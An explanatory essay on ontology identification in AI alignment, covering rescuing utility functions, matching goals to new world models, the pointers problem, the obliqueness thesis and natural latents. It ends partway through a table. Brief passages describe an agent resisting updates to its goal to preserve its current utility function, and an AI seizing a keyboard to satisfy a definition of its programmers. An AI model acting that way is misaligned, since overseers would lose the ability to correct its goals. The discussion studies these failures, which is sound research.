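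### Rescuing the utility function

To settle what prediction leaves open, Yudkowsky proposes in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* that when X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default feel about Y the way we felt about X. He imagines people who value warmth in the world for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Picturing bouncing particles doesn't give them a warm feeling, so they might decide that the universe contains no real heat and that nothing in it was ever worth valuing for its warmth. Yudkowsky thinks they should instead decide that heat is made of moving particles and go on valuing it, still preferring a warm summer to a cold winter if they did before.

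He explicitly makes this a claim about what people *should* do. Someone confused by the discovery could come to value the motion of particles, or could stop caring about warmth altogether. A person who had fully adopted either resolution would see no reason to switch, so a desire for consistency can't decide between them. He appeals instead to the intuitions of people who haven't chosen yet, arguing that it isn't very sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. AIXI-atomic, whose utility function counts only carbon that is fundamental to physics, behaves as though its programmers had chosen the second resolution.

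The norm applies only once somebody knows how the old concept maps onto the new model, for example that heat is particle motion. Even then, some cases are awkward. People who had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing would learn that they are physically different, and would have to decide whether both still matter.

In another case, people once believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and built a moral theory around it. Yudkowsky thinks they can go back to the feeling about warmth that they had before the theory and rescue that, rather than look for the closest thing to caloric in modern physics, which might be electricity. He leaves open how far to take this approach. Rejecting every moral theory with a factual mistake in its history might mean rejecting equal rights too, because many people's belief in equal rights may have developed partly through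 a belief that God created all souls equal.

An AI with a hand-written utility function has no earlier feeling to go back to. If its programmers had told it to maximize caloric, the AI would lack their reasons for choosing that goal unless they had also found some way to refer to those reasons.

### Searching the new model for a description

De Blanc's translation starts from a utility function over an old model. Hibbard's method, which matches a designer's description against the model the agent has learned, avoids the need for one. The agent takes the single most probable model *q* given its history *h*, and computes the utility of that history as

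u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

where *z* runs over the possible histories of the model's hidden states. If the utility is 1 when there is a diamond in the drawer and 0 otherwise, and the model gives an 80% probability to the diamond being there, the result is 0.8 whether or not the webcam can see into the drawer.

When the model changes, the agent can run the matching procedure again. If nothing in the new model fits, it either fails or keeps exploring in case it finds something that does. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, adds that mistakes in the model become mistakes in the goal. In his example, an agent that models a pistol as a hair dryer may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair.

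The other problem is that the agent may resist the update. Suppose its current utility function counts 15 degrees as warm, and it predicts that tomorrow's rematching will count 15 degrees as cold. Its future self would then stop producing rooms at 15 degrees, which is a loss under its current utility function, so it has a reason to block the rematching. Hibbard's earlier paper argued that, under some usual assumptions, an agent will not choose to modify its own utility function. That eases the worry about self-delusion, but the same tendency works against any later correction of the goal. He suggests separating the agent's work into two stages, but prefers a more general design in which the agent also models itself.

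Some formal work avoids the matching problem by putting utility inside the model from the start. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) studies an agent who revises her causal model of the world, and it treats utility as a specially marked variable in that model. The paper calls it perhaps reasonable to assume that she can always determine her own utility, although its results don't require this. The assumption suits a person judging whether she enjoyed a meal, but for a diamond maximizer it would mean having a reliable way to measure how much diamond there is.

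Arbital suggests making Hibbard's kind of matching easier by restricting the language of the AI's hypotheses. Designers could require every hypothesis to be a dynamic Bayesian network instead of allowing any program. Such a network is a set of variables with arrows showing which ones influence which others from one moment to the next. These networks can still represent a huge range of worlds, and they contain causes that a goal can refer to. A richer language might also have objects and categories of similar objects. The hope is that the best hypothesis would already contain diamond as a category, perhaps number 803,844, and that the programmers would know how to find it in the list.

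To find the category, the programmers could describe what carbon should look like. Arbital's example describes things made of six small parts of one kind, near six of a second kind and six of a third, with each thing bound to four similar things in a tetrahedral structure by sharing parts of the first kind. A program could search for things that fit this description each time its world model changes. If the three kinds of parts are electrons, protons and neutrons, the description excludes carbon-14, which has eight neutrons, so whoever writes it has already decided that carbon-14 doesn't count as carbon.

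Arbital lists some toy problems for this approach. The easiest is to learn a simple Bayesian network and pursue a goal about something in it that the agent doesn't observe directly, and Hibbard's hidden-variable example already seems to solve it. In the next problem, new information changes the model and the agent must smoothly adjust what it is aiming at, which his example doesn't cover. The restriction also has a basic difficulty, because a language general enough to describe the real world is probably general enough to describe a computer. The best hypothesis could therefore be a readable network that simulates an unreadable program.

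Researchers now build agents with readable world models. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes a system for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark on which the agent has to work out what its actions do. The system writes its model partly in plain language and partly in Python, listing the objects it has found, their types and their relations, and it keeps a separate model of the reward. A person could look up a type by name. However, the system infers its goal as one more unknown fact about its environment. A diamond maximizer could not learn its goal this way, because the goal comes from its designers and the environment contains no evidence about which goal they meant.

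### Defining diamonds as the causes of pictures

If the AI's hypotheses include causes, its designers could define a diamond without mentioning what it is made of. They would collect pictures of diamonds and tell the AI that a diamond is whatever caused the pictures.

Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* shows how people can refer to something in this way. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. Imagine scientists who live in such a world and see only the readings of two sensors, each of which fires on 0.1% of time steps. If the sensors were independent, the second would fire exactly 100 steps after the first on 0.0001% of time steps, but the scientists observe this on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. They infer that some object travels from one sensor to the other and call it a "glider", without knowing that it is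 a pattern of five switched-on cells. If they later discovered the cells, they could easily say what the word had referred to all along.

But a picture has many causes, including the camera, the light and the photographer, so the definition has to pick out the right one. Christiano raised another objection, which Arbital records as a security note. An advanced AI might realize that distant superintelligences could be simulating AIs just like it and feeding them the same pictures. Suppose, for illustration, that it believes there are 999 simulated copies of it for every real one and can't tell which it is. It should then be 99.9% confident that its pictures come from a simulator's machinery. "The most probable cause of these pictures" would refer to something inside that machinery, chosen by whoever runs the simulations. They don't need to contact the AI, as long as it can predict what they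 would do.

Unlike the failure of AIXI-atomic, this one can affect an AI that has the physics right. It only arises if the AI can reason about distant superintelligences and thinks it might be one of its simulated copies. Weak systems are therefore probably safe from it, but a stronger reasoner is more likely to think of this possibility and take it seriously.

### Several levels of detail, and asking the programmers

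A model with several levels could keep a goal stable by attaching it to a level that rarely changes. The utility function would refer to diamonds at the level where the AI thinks about gems and drill bits, and a discovery about quarks would only change how that level connects to the ones below. When Arbital described this idea, nobody had proposed a way to do probability theory with such models, even given unlimited computing power. Arbital suggested starting with two levels, perhaps using a half adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits. One level would represent the addition and the other the parts of the circuit. The AI should be able to fill in the lower level only where it needs to, and it should learn the connection between the levels from evidence instead of having programmers build it in.

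Even if that worked, the connection between levels would be another map, and it could leave borderline cases undecided, as the heater maps did. The approach also assumes that the new model will still contain the level people care about. John Wentworth's work on natural latents, quantities that different models of the same data would have to share, is an attempt to find out when that assumption holds.

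When several translations fit, the AI could ask its programmers. Arbital recommends this over optimizing for a mixture of the possible meanings, especially when those meanings call for different strategies. Suppose the agent in the heater example thinks its programmers are equally likely to say that 15 degrees is warm or that it is cold. If it doesn't ask, it uses the boiler and expects a utility of 0.6. If it asks, it can use the mild heater after "warm" and the boiler after "cold", so it expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

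But the AI has to find the programmers in its new model before it can ask them anything. If it defines them through its inputs, as whoever types on a certain keyboard, the definition fails when someone replaces the keyboard, and the AI could satisfy it by taking over the keyboard itself. Arbital suggests that the AI might identify its programmers as the agents who caused its code. That is a causal definition, so Christiano's objection seems to apply again. An AI that believes it is in a simulation would conclude that the simulators caused its code and would ask them instead.

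Arbital nonetheless counts ontology identification among the problems that developers are more likely to avoid in practice, at least for an AI that carries out instructions using algorithms its programmers understand. The programmers may be able to redefine the AI's goal by hand each time its world model changes, if they can read the changes as fast as the AI makes them or if routine changes leave some levels of the model intact. This depends on people being able to read the model, which is much easier with a world model written in Python than with one stored in the weights of a large neural network.

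## Human values that refer to things in the human's own model

De Blanc's translation method starts from a utility function that is already written down. A person's utility function, if they have one, is in their head, and so is the world model it refers to. Alice cares whether her friend Bob is happy, but she never observes his happiness. She infers it from seeing him smile and hearing him say he is fine. Bob's happiness is a latent variable in her world model, like most of the other things she values.

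Wentworth described the resulting difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), taking the name from earlier posts by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. Wentworth models a person as an ideal agent with a causal model of the world who chooses the action with the highest expected utility, where utility depends mostly on the model's latent variables. The pointers problem is to say what, if anything, in the real world or in another agent's model corresponds to those variables, and what "corresponds" means.

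Alice cares about whether Bob is actually happy, and she can only describe his happiness in terms of her own model of the world. Alignment would be easier if people valued their observations, but an AI that taught Bob to smile more would not be helping Alice, because she wants him to be happy, not just to look happy to her. She doesn't value particular arrangements of molecules either, since people cared about their friends long before anyone had heard of molecules.

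Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to learn someone's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In some of these worlds, a genocide is happening in a country that gets little attention. The person ranks a world low only if its pictures show mass graves, and most of those pictures come from news reports. The AI concludes that people want mass killings kept out of the news. Asking the person to rank the AI's possible actions instead would avoid this mistake only if the person could predict each action's results and had the concepts to understand them. Someone who lived before modern biology, for example, could not sensibly rank a plan that involved genetic engineering.

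A person's choices don't reveal everything they value, even if the person is perfectly rational. Suppose Alice's utility is F + k × S, where F is Bob's happiness, S is a stranger's happiness, and k is how much she cares about the stranger. Alice can never affect S, so she makes the same choices whether k is 0 or 1. An AI that can affect S might have to choose between a plan that raises F by 1 and another that raises S by 10. It should choose the first plan if k is 0 and the second if k is 1, but Alice's past choices provide no evidence about k.

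An AI that planned with Alice's world model would share her mistakes about the world. If it used its own model, that model might not contain the things she values.

### A table and a ghost

Suppose Alice wants to keep her grandmother's old table in good condition and has promised her grandmother's ghost that she will set a place at it every Sunday.

Tables don't appear in fundamental physics, but "table" still describes a real pattern, and examining one table tells you something about others. Wentworth makes this point about trees. He thinks even an alien with a radically different world model could recognize them as a repeating pattern. The AI can therefore find the thing Alice means and use its own, better knowledge to look after it. If it detects woodworm in a table leg that Alice believes is sound, it should treat the leg.

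The AI will find nothing in its own model that corresponds to the ghost. Suppose Alice's utility function includes a term for the ghost's contentment. In the AI's model, no action can change that contentment, so the term can't affect its choice, and the AI would stop laying the ghost's place. If it planned with Alice's model instead, it would keep laying the place, but it might also spend her savings on a medium to find out what else the ghost would like. Alice may not want either outcome.

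A participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post described someone who justifies nearly everything as making their ancestors happy, then learns that those ancestors no longer exist. This person might give up all the values they justified this way, or keep them without the justification. They might also reinterpret "making ancestors happy" as something more abstract, or keep most of the values and revise those that ancestor worship had distorted. Alice has the same options. She will probably continue laying the place if she does it to remember her grandmother, but she may be relieved to stop if she does it because she fears being haunted.

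According to another comment, the right response depends on the person's preferences, so nobody should impose a general rule for matching one model to another. For Alice, this suggests that the AI should keep laying the place, which takes very little effort, until she has had a chance to learn the facts and decide.

### Whether people already know how to do this

Most of what people value may be like the table. One commenter in a debate about AI goals observed that physics students don't usually change their tastes in art, or stop having sex, after an introductory course in quantum mechanics. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, a commenter proposed that an AI should work out what concepts people have, adjust them in ways people would endorse on reflection, and then use them. The same commenter thought it very sceptical to suppose that almost nothing people care about could fit into a more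 accurate worldview. The participant who had brought up the ancestors agreed, and said the problem was with AI designs that don't work this way.

The argument from physics students assumes that the students replace their ontology, that their values survive the replacement, and that an AI could do the same with much larger changes. Wei Dai's account of ontological crises in humans casts doubt on the first assumption. He argues that people's everyday models consist of themselves, other people and "dumb matter". Pain in such a model is something like a label attached to a person. Students who learn quantum mechanics keep this model and add some formulas for special circumstances. They never have to decide which patterns of particles count as pain, so their values can still refer to the old model.

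Dai contrasts this with a robot that collects spare change around a house. Its utility function takes a list of household objects as input. When a prankster replaces the robot's world model with one based on particle physics, the function no longer receives that list, and the robot crashes.

Dai doubts that people can put off the translation forever. In the future, someone might have a huge number of copies running on different kinds of hardware, or merge with others into a group mind with no clear boundaries, and the everyday model gives no way to tell which of the results is "me". He suggests that there may be no principled way to extend human values to such cases, because our world models evolved piecemeal. This is the weakest part of his argument, since it rests mostly on nobody having found a way. He is undecided, and also raises the hope of a general algorithm for moving from any ontology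 to any other.

People disagree about whether humans have ever been through a serious ontological crisis. The LessWrong wiki entry *Ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear example. Dai thinks this is a mild crisis at most, because a world model without God still contains people and objects. One reader objected that somebody who derives every obligation from God's will would have no obligations left after losing faith. Dai questioned whether anyone's values work like that, since religious people often break what they believe are God's commands.

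The physics-student example was meant to refute an essayist, who replied that a course in quantum mechanics doesn't make anyone vastly more intelligent. The commenter answered that if goals change only when intelligence rises enormously, the change of ontology may not be what changes them. The example shows that learning new physics isn't enough by itself to disrupt someone's values, but nobody has observed what a very large increase in intelligence would do.

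The proposal to adjust concepts in ways people would endorse is weak for a different reason, because it assumes that reflection leads to one answer. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), the researcher says that a car painted a slightly different colour is obviously still a car, but that after an extreme change of ontology it may be really unclear what to do.

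*Science-informed normativity* (2022) gives an example of two people with very similar values who make the same improvement to their ontology but reach different conclusions on reflection. Both believe that coercion is wrong, and both come to think of their own minds as collections of subagents, in which a moral subagent pressures the others by making them feel guilty. One person decides that the rule against coercion covers only other people. The other decides that it also covers what happens inside their own head, and lets the moral subagent impose its will less. An AI that knew only their original values could not have told which conclusion either of them would endorse.

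### Ngo's compression argument

The alignment researcher Richard Ngo argues that an AI's goals may become simpler as it becomes more intelligent. He assumes that more intelligent systems represent the world in more compressed ways, that goals are among those representations, and that the pressure to compress applies to them too. He also assumes that the simplest goals resemble "squiggle-maximization", which means filling the universe with copies of some tiny pattern. If these premises still hold at very high levels of intelligence, an AI that starts out caring about Alice's meals could end up caring about something like squiggles.

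A critic replied that a goal doesn't shrink when the world model does, because the AI reinterprets the goal as faithfully as it can in the new ontology. Ngo answered that goals and beliefs aren't fully distinct. In people, having the goal of achieving X often seems roughly the same as having a deep-rooted belief that X would be good, and he says his own mind tries to simplify his moral goals much as it simplifies his beliefs. The premise that goals are simplified like beliefs needs more support than one person's introspection, because the conclusion doesn't follow if compression affects only beliefs.

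Another commenter pointed out that more intelligent minds also represent more things. A dog seems to have more complex goals than a paramecium, and the mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most people couldn't understand. So each goal might become more compact while the full set of goals became more complicated. Ngo also makes the weaker claim that a superintelligence is less likely than a human to have goals about confused concepts such as souls. This claim applies much more to Alice's ghost than to her table.

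### Taylor's Obliqueness Thesis

Alignment researchers often rely on the orthogonality thesis, which says that an agent with any level of intelligence could have any final goal. A strong form adds that the only difficulty in such an agent existing is how hard its goal is to pursue. Taylor uses the term Diagonality Thesis for the opposite view, that all agents converge on the same goals as their intelligence increases. In 2024 she rejected both the strong form and the Diagonality Thesis. Her Obliqueness Thesis says that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values the same, and that minds don't separate neatly into beliefs that respond to reasoning and values that don't.

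One of her arguments is that the natural way to state a utility function is in terms of some ontology, and more intelligent agents tend to adopt more realistic ones. If nobody can carry the old function over intact to the new ontology, values will vary with intelligence.

Translation would be easy if each new ontology only added detail to the old one. Taylor thinks the history of physics doesn't follow this pattern, so a translation has to warp the old concepts to make them fit. One could measure the warping and minimize it, roughly as de Blanc's method does, but Taylor thinks the choice of measure is more like a preference than something rationality could settle.

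She also argues that an agent's choices don't reveal how much they depend on its beliefs and how much on its values. Suppose a farmer thinks rain and drought are equally likely. Rice has a utility of 4 in rain and 0 in drought, while wheat has 0 in rain and 3 in drought. The expected utilities are 2 for rice and 1.5 for wheat, so the farmer plants rice. A second farmer thinks rain is twice as likely as drought but cares half as much about what happens when it rains. For the second farmer, the expected utilities are 2/3 × 2 = 1.33 for rice and 1/3 × 3 = 1 for wheat. The second farmer's expected utilities are always two-thirds of the first's, so the two will make the same choice between any crops.

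Taylor reasons that if beliefs and values are interchangeable in this way, and beliefs change with intelligence, then values probably do too. But the example shows only that someone watching the farmers can't tell their beliefs from their values. A designer who programmed a farming robot would know which numbers were probabilities and which were utilities. Taylor considers this one of her weaker arguments.

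Her case is stronger for humans, whose brains don't seem to have a distinct part for values. The 2025 essay *Ah Motiva 2* illustrates this with friendship. Part of being someone's friend is noticing them across the street, and having habits and skills that work best when they are there. If someone lost everything they knew about a friend, seeing that friend might still give them a warm feeling, but it would probably fade quickly. The essay leaves open whether a more cleanly designed mind could keep its values separate.

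Taylor concludes that it is impossible to align a superintelligence with the values humans already have. The weakest premise is that no satisfactory translation exists. She says she has looked at the problem for a while and isn't convinced that there is one, but would change her mind if someone found it. Dai replied that the failure of current proposals is very weak evidence that the problem is unsolvable. The thesis also leaves open how much values change. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are "3 degrees off", or almost diagonal, while one commenter suggested 60 degrees. She admits that it is unclear what her number measures.

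### Failing to rebind, and starting with too little

In a discussion of Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett's report on why powerful AI might become misaligned, a commenter distinguished two ways an AI could lose track of human values.

An AI might *fail to rebind* its goal when its ontology changes. AIXI-atomic is an extreme case. A less extreme AI might stop caring about warmth when it learned that heat is moving particles. The commenter guessed that a sufficiently intelligent and reflective AI might naturally see the connection and rebind its values correctly, but that its values could drift far before it did so.

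Alternatively, the AI's first ontology might be too poor to express what people value. Suppose Alice's AI starts out with concepts for nutrients, mealtimes and smiles, and its designers use those to define "eating well" as best they can. The AI later learns about friendship, tradition and taste. A person who had defined eating well so crudely would see at once that these matter too. The AI lacks the intuitions behind the definition, so it might rebind its goal to the new ontology without any error and still go on counting nutrients and smiles, in ever finer detail.

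A better method of rebinding would prevent the drift but wouldn't help with the missing concepts. The commenter expected concepts like "tree" to cause little trouble, because very different minds would share them, but thought "happiness" was much harder to specify. An AI with a narrow task may not need such concepts. Gillen agreed both problems were important but wasn't sure rebinding was the right approach, because he didn't understand well enough how a world model can or should work.

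### Ants trying to align humans

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer supposes that ants have somehow aligned humans with their own interests. The ants stand for people and the humans for a superintelligent AI. He assumes the alignment works as designed and asks whether the ants should be pleased with the result. The chapter is mostly seven short memoirs by ant-aligned humans, each of whom was aligned using a different design.

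In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters, but never study disease, so they can do nothing when colonies start to die. Humans who enjoy killing anteaters breed more of them on farms. When the ants let humans do research but restrict them to actions that ants can recognize, the humans lead infected ants away from the colony but are not allowed to use an antifungal. In another memoir, the ants make the ant hill sacred and let humans change everything else. The humans take over other planets to protect the ants, who stay on Earth even though they might have liked to spread to other planets in slightly modified hills.

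The last memoir comes closest to the proposal that an AI should adjust our concepts in ways we would endorse. In it, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides, after some controversy, that they would probably like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand it would no longer be like actual ants. If the Council instead maximized the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting on its own view of what is good for them.

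Wentworth asks what a human concept refers to in a better model. Conitzer adds the problem of options that human concepts weren't made to cover. For example, an AI could know exactly what ants mean by "hill" and still not know whether they would accept a modified hill on Mars.

Conitzer's argument assumes that the AI is as far beyond us as we are beyond ants, and that we don't enhance our own minds. Unlike ants, people can learn new concepts from explanations, so an AI that was only somewhat more intelligent could describe the unfamiliar options and ask us about them. Conitzer finds no reason to be confident that humans can understand everything important, and notes that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. He suggests that aligning a superintelligence really well may require solving all of philosophy, though he adds that computer scientists often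 find useful approximate solutions to problems they can't solve efficiently in general.

### Whether human values form a utility function

Wentworth gives his idealized person a utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a utility function can only approximate real people's values. Under a utility function, any two outcomes are either exactly equal or one is better. But people sometimes face options that are good or bad in such different ways that neither seems better, yet they don't seem equal. In the paper's example, someone has to choose between staying in a democracy, where they would be at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

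A small change to the example shows why no set of numbers can represent this person. Suppose they can't rank staying and moving, and someone then offers them $100 to stay. Staying with the money is clearly better than staying without it. If staying and moving had been exactly equal, the $100 would settle the matter in favour of staying, but the person may be just as undecided as before. Two separate scores can represent this:

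| | Freedom | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 9 | 2.0 |
| Stay with $100 | 9 | 2.1 |
| Move | 2 | 9.0 |

Staying with the money is at least as good as staying without it on both scores, but neither is better on both scores than moving. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people have incomplete preferences, and they recommend representations of this kind, among others.

The pointers problem remains even if a single number can't represent a person's values. One reply in the discussion of Wentworth's post accepted that people's values probably leave some options unranked, but pointed out that even a partial ranking depends on latent variables in the person's model. An AI would still have to find out what "freedom" refers to in that model.

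Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people *construct* their preferences from reasons and values, using concepts such as health, beauty and helpfulness that both describe and evaluate. Judging whether an action was helpful, for example, means estimating what the other person was trying to do and whether the action contributed to it. In their proposed model of a decision, people evaluate the options separately under each concept, combine the results into a ranking as far as they can, and then act on it. If this is right, Alice may have no preference about an unfamiliar option until she works one out. The AI would therefore need to learn how she evaluates and weighs things, and apply those procedures to parts of its world model that hers lacks.

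## When two different models must contain the same concept

An AI looking after Alice's table can find the table in its own model, but not the ghost. A goal stated in human terms carries over to the AI's model only if that model contains the human concepts in some form. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is the conjecture that the model usually will contain them.

Wentworth bases the hypothesis on how people summarize. They normally describe a part of the world by the information in it that matters far away. To someone across the room, a table's shape, colour and position matter, but the arrangement of fibres inside the wood does not. Such a summary is tiny compared with the full detail. According to the hypothesis, most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and a wide range of minds arrive at roughly the same ones.

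Everyday life offers some evidence that different models share concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must do nearly all the work of finding possible meanings before they hear the word, as Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents*. Trained neural networks also seem to contain many concepts that people recognize, although people produced most of the text and photographs those networks learned from. None of this guarantees that an AI with a very different model would share our concepts, since two models can make exactly the same predictions and have nothing in common inside. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions under which a concept in one model must also exist in the other.

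### Natural latents

Divide some data into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is a *natural latent* over those parts if it satisfies two conditions. The first is *mediation*, which means that the parts are independent given the latent:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Once you know Λ, learning one part tells you nothing more about the other. The second condition is *redundancy*, which means that each part alone is enough to work out the latent:

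Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. You can measure the temperature in either of two well-separated chunks of the gas, so redundancy holds. Once you know the temperature, the exact motions of the molecules in one chunk don't help you predict those in the other, so mediation holds too. Both conditions are approximate.

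A complete list of the molecules in the first chunk would satisfy mediation, but nobody could reconstruct it from the second chunk. A constant satisfies redundancy, since anyone can work it out from either chunk, but it doesn't explain why the two chunks tend to be hot at the same time.

Many pairs of variables have no natural latent. Suppose two yes-or-no sensors agree 75% of the time. Neither reading determines the other, so only a constant satisfies redundancy exactly, and a constant doesn't explain the agreement. An exact natural latent exists only if the two parts are independent given some quantity that can be determined from either part alone.

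### The theorem and its proof

Suppose Alice's model has a latent A and the AI's model has a latent B. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two agents split the data into X₁ and X₂ in the same way and that both latents satisfy mediation. Their most important assumption is that both models give the same probability to every possible value of the data. The agents may disagree about any other data. Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that A is a function of B, whatever latent the AI uses, if and only if A is a natural latent.

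The argument that a natural latent is enough starts with redundancy, which means that Alice can calculate A from either part of the data, X₁ or X₂, and always get the same answer. The AI makes the same predictions about the data, so its model also implies that the two results always agree. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent once B is known, so the two results are independent too. But independent results can always agree only if neither varies. If, for some value of B, A were 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, the results would agree only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Each value of B therefore allows only one value of A, so A is a function of B.

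For the converse, suppose A must be a function of every latent the AI might use. The AI could use X₁ itself as its latent, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. It could use X₂ for the same reason. A must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, which is exactly redundancy.

In practice the conditions hold only approximately, and the theorem has a form that tolerates this:

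H(A | B) ≤ ε_med + 2 × ε_red

The left side is the entropy of A given B, the average number of bits someone who knows B would still need to determine A. On the right, ε_med measures how far X₁ and X₂ are from being independent given B, and ε_red is the most uncertainty about A that remains when only one of the two parts is known. ε_red is doubled because the proof uses it once for each part.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that replaces its own theory. Suppose an old concept is a natural latent over two parts of the world that the old theory predicted correctly. If the new theory makes the same predictions about those parts and fully explains how they depend on each other, the old concept will be a function of the new theory's latents. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to check whether a concept is likely to outlast their current theory. Unlike de Blanc's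 method, which searches for the best available translation between two models, this theorem gives conditions under which a translation must exist.

### A coin with an unknown bias

Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin flipped 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. At the start, every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

If 700 of the first 1,000 flips land heads, the estimated bias is 0.7, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0145. The true bias is very probably between 0.67 and 0.73. The second half gives a similar range but a different estimate. Neither half determines the exact bias, so it fails redundancy.

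A coarser latent does much better. Let A be the side that came up more often in the first half. The first half determines A completely, and the second half nearly always does. If the second half contains 600 heads, heads almost certainly came up more often in the first half too. With 550 heads, the probability is about 99%, which leaves about 0.1 bits of uncertainty. With 510 heads, the probability is only about 67%, which leaves 0.91 bits. Such close results are rare, and the average uncertainty over all possible counts is 0.058 bits.

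The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero and the bound is 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The first half of the flips fully determines which side won, so a more careful count of the errors lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. Someone who knows nothing about the coin needs a full bit to learn which side won. Any latent that makes the two halves independent must therefore supply at least 94% of that bit.

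The AI might not have a concept of bias. It could describe the coin by its centre of mass, or by some quantity that nobody has named. Suppose this quantity carried no information about which side the coin favours. Given the quantity's value, the AI would treat the winners of the two halves as independent, with either side equally likely to win each half, and would expect them to match half the time. But they match about 98% of the time, and the AI must predict this because it makes the same predictions as Alice. Its latent must therefore contain the information in some form.

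A finer latent carries more information but satisfies redundancy less well. Suppose A is the interval of width 0.1 that contains the first half's share of heads, such as 0.6 to 0.7. This latent holds about 3.3 bits, and roughly 0.44 bits remain uncertain given the second half, because the share can now fall near any of nine boundaries instead of one. Redundancy also depends on how the data is split. It nearly holds between the two halves but fails badly between single flips, because a single flip reveals very little about the bias.

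### What the theorem doesn't provide

The theorem doesn't show that human values depend on natural latents. A diamond in a closed drawer leaves no trace in the webcam's footage, so no part of the footage determines whether it is there. Bob's happiness might be a natural latent if Alice could hear it in his voice on Monday and see it in his face on Tuesday, but not if he hides it well. A commenter on *Natural Latents* called this the remaining challenge, because people often care about things that data from typical sensors doesn't come close to determining.

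The same commenter saw a possible use for the theorem when its conditions do hold. If people and an AI agree in advance on their predictions about some future data, the AI could collect it. People could then work out the latent they care about from the AI's latent, without seeing the data themselves. One author agreed in principle but expected this kind of updating to cause trouble when the initial agreement isn't exact.

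Someone can know that A is a function of B without knowing where B is in a network or what the function is. The proof allows the AI to use the raw first half of the data as its latent. The AI's model would then contain the coin's favoured side only in the sense that a video of the flips contains it. The theorem also sets no limit on how long the function takes to compute. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents. In the comments, one of them said that anyone trying to apply the results directly to large language models was "probably very deeply confused".

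### Agents whose predictions nearly agree

The theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but it can fail when the two agents' predictions agree only approximately. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample in which a line carries a message of a million random bits. X₁ is the message sent, and X₂ is what arrives. If the line works, X₂ is identical to X₁, and the natural latent is the whole message. If the line is broken, X₂ is unrelated noise, and the natural latent is empty.

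Suppose one agent believes that the line works, the other believes that it is broken, and each assigns a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰ to being wrong. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction. Their natural latents differ by a million bits, though each satisfies its conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. A longer message would widen the gap between the latents but leave the divergence at about 50 bits.

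A commenter on the counterexample doubted that two agents trained on somewhat different data would differ in this way. Another wasn't sure that natural latents *should* survive small updates. The agents in the example could also easily settle their disagreement about the line by comparing one sent message with what arrived. Such a check helps in familiar situations, but an AI's predictions are most likely to differ from ours in new kinds of situations.

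One reader of *Natural Latents* hoped that if a superintelligence were only slightly better than people at predicting some part of the world, its latents for that part would have to match ours approximately. An author replied that the paper's theorem doesn't establish this in general. He added that a version based on Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which weights programs by length as AIXI does, is robust to such small differences.

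A second difficulty is how often natural latents exist. Wentworth and Lorell also use a looser definition, the *stochastic* natural latent, in which knowing any one of X₁, X₂ and Λ makes the other two approximately independent. The coin's exact bias comes fairly close, because after one half of the data has been seen, the other adds only about half a bit of information about the bias. They conjectured that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, one of the stricter kind also exists, with a comparable error. The conjecture matters because the looser kind is easier to look for in data, but the stricter kind gives cleaner guarantees.

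They announced a proof in 2025 under the title *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". One step turned out to be invalid. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation* proved a related result using a different measure of error, but left open whether the rest of the theory should adopt that measure. A note on the original announcement now links to a new proof from August 2026. The translation theorem holds without the conjecture, but how widely it applies depends on whether the conjecture is true.

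### Condensation

The researcher Sam Eisenstat published a second theory of shared concepts, *condensation*, in 2025. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The goal is to minimize the total amount of text the clerk has to fetch for an answer. If two subjects both use differential equations, it helps to put the equations in their own notebook, tagged with both subjects. Ordinary compression doesn't encourage this, because the shortest encoding of a whole library may be a jumble that the clerk has to decode completely before answering anything.

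Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, either animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". The topic contains one bit, and so does the choice of each word. The costs in bits depend on where the topic is filed:

| | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
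| Information in the answer | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
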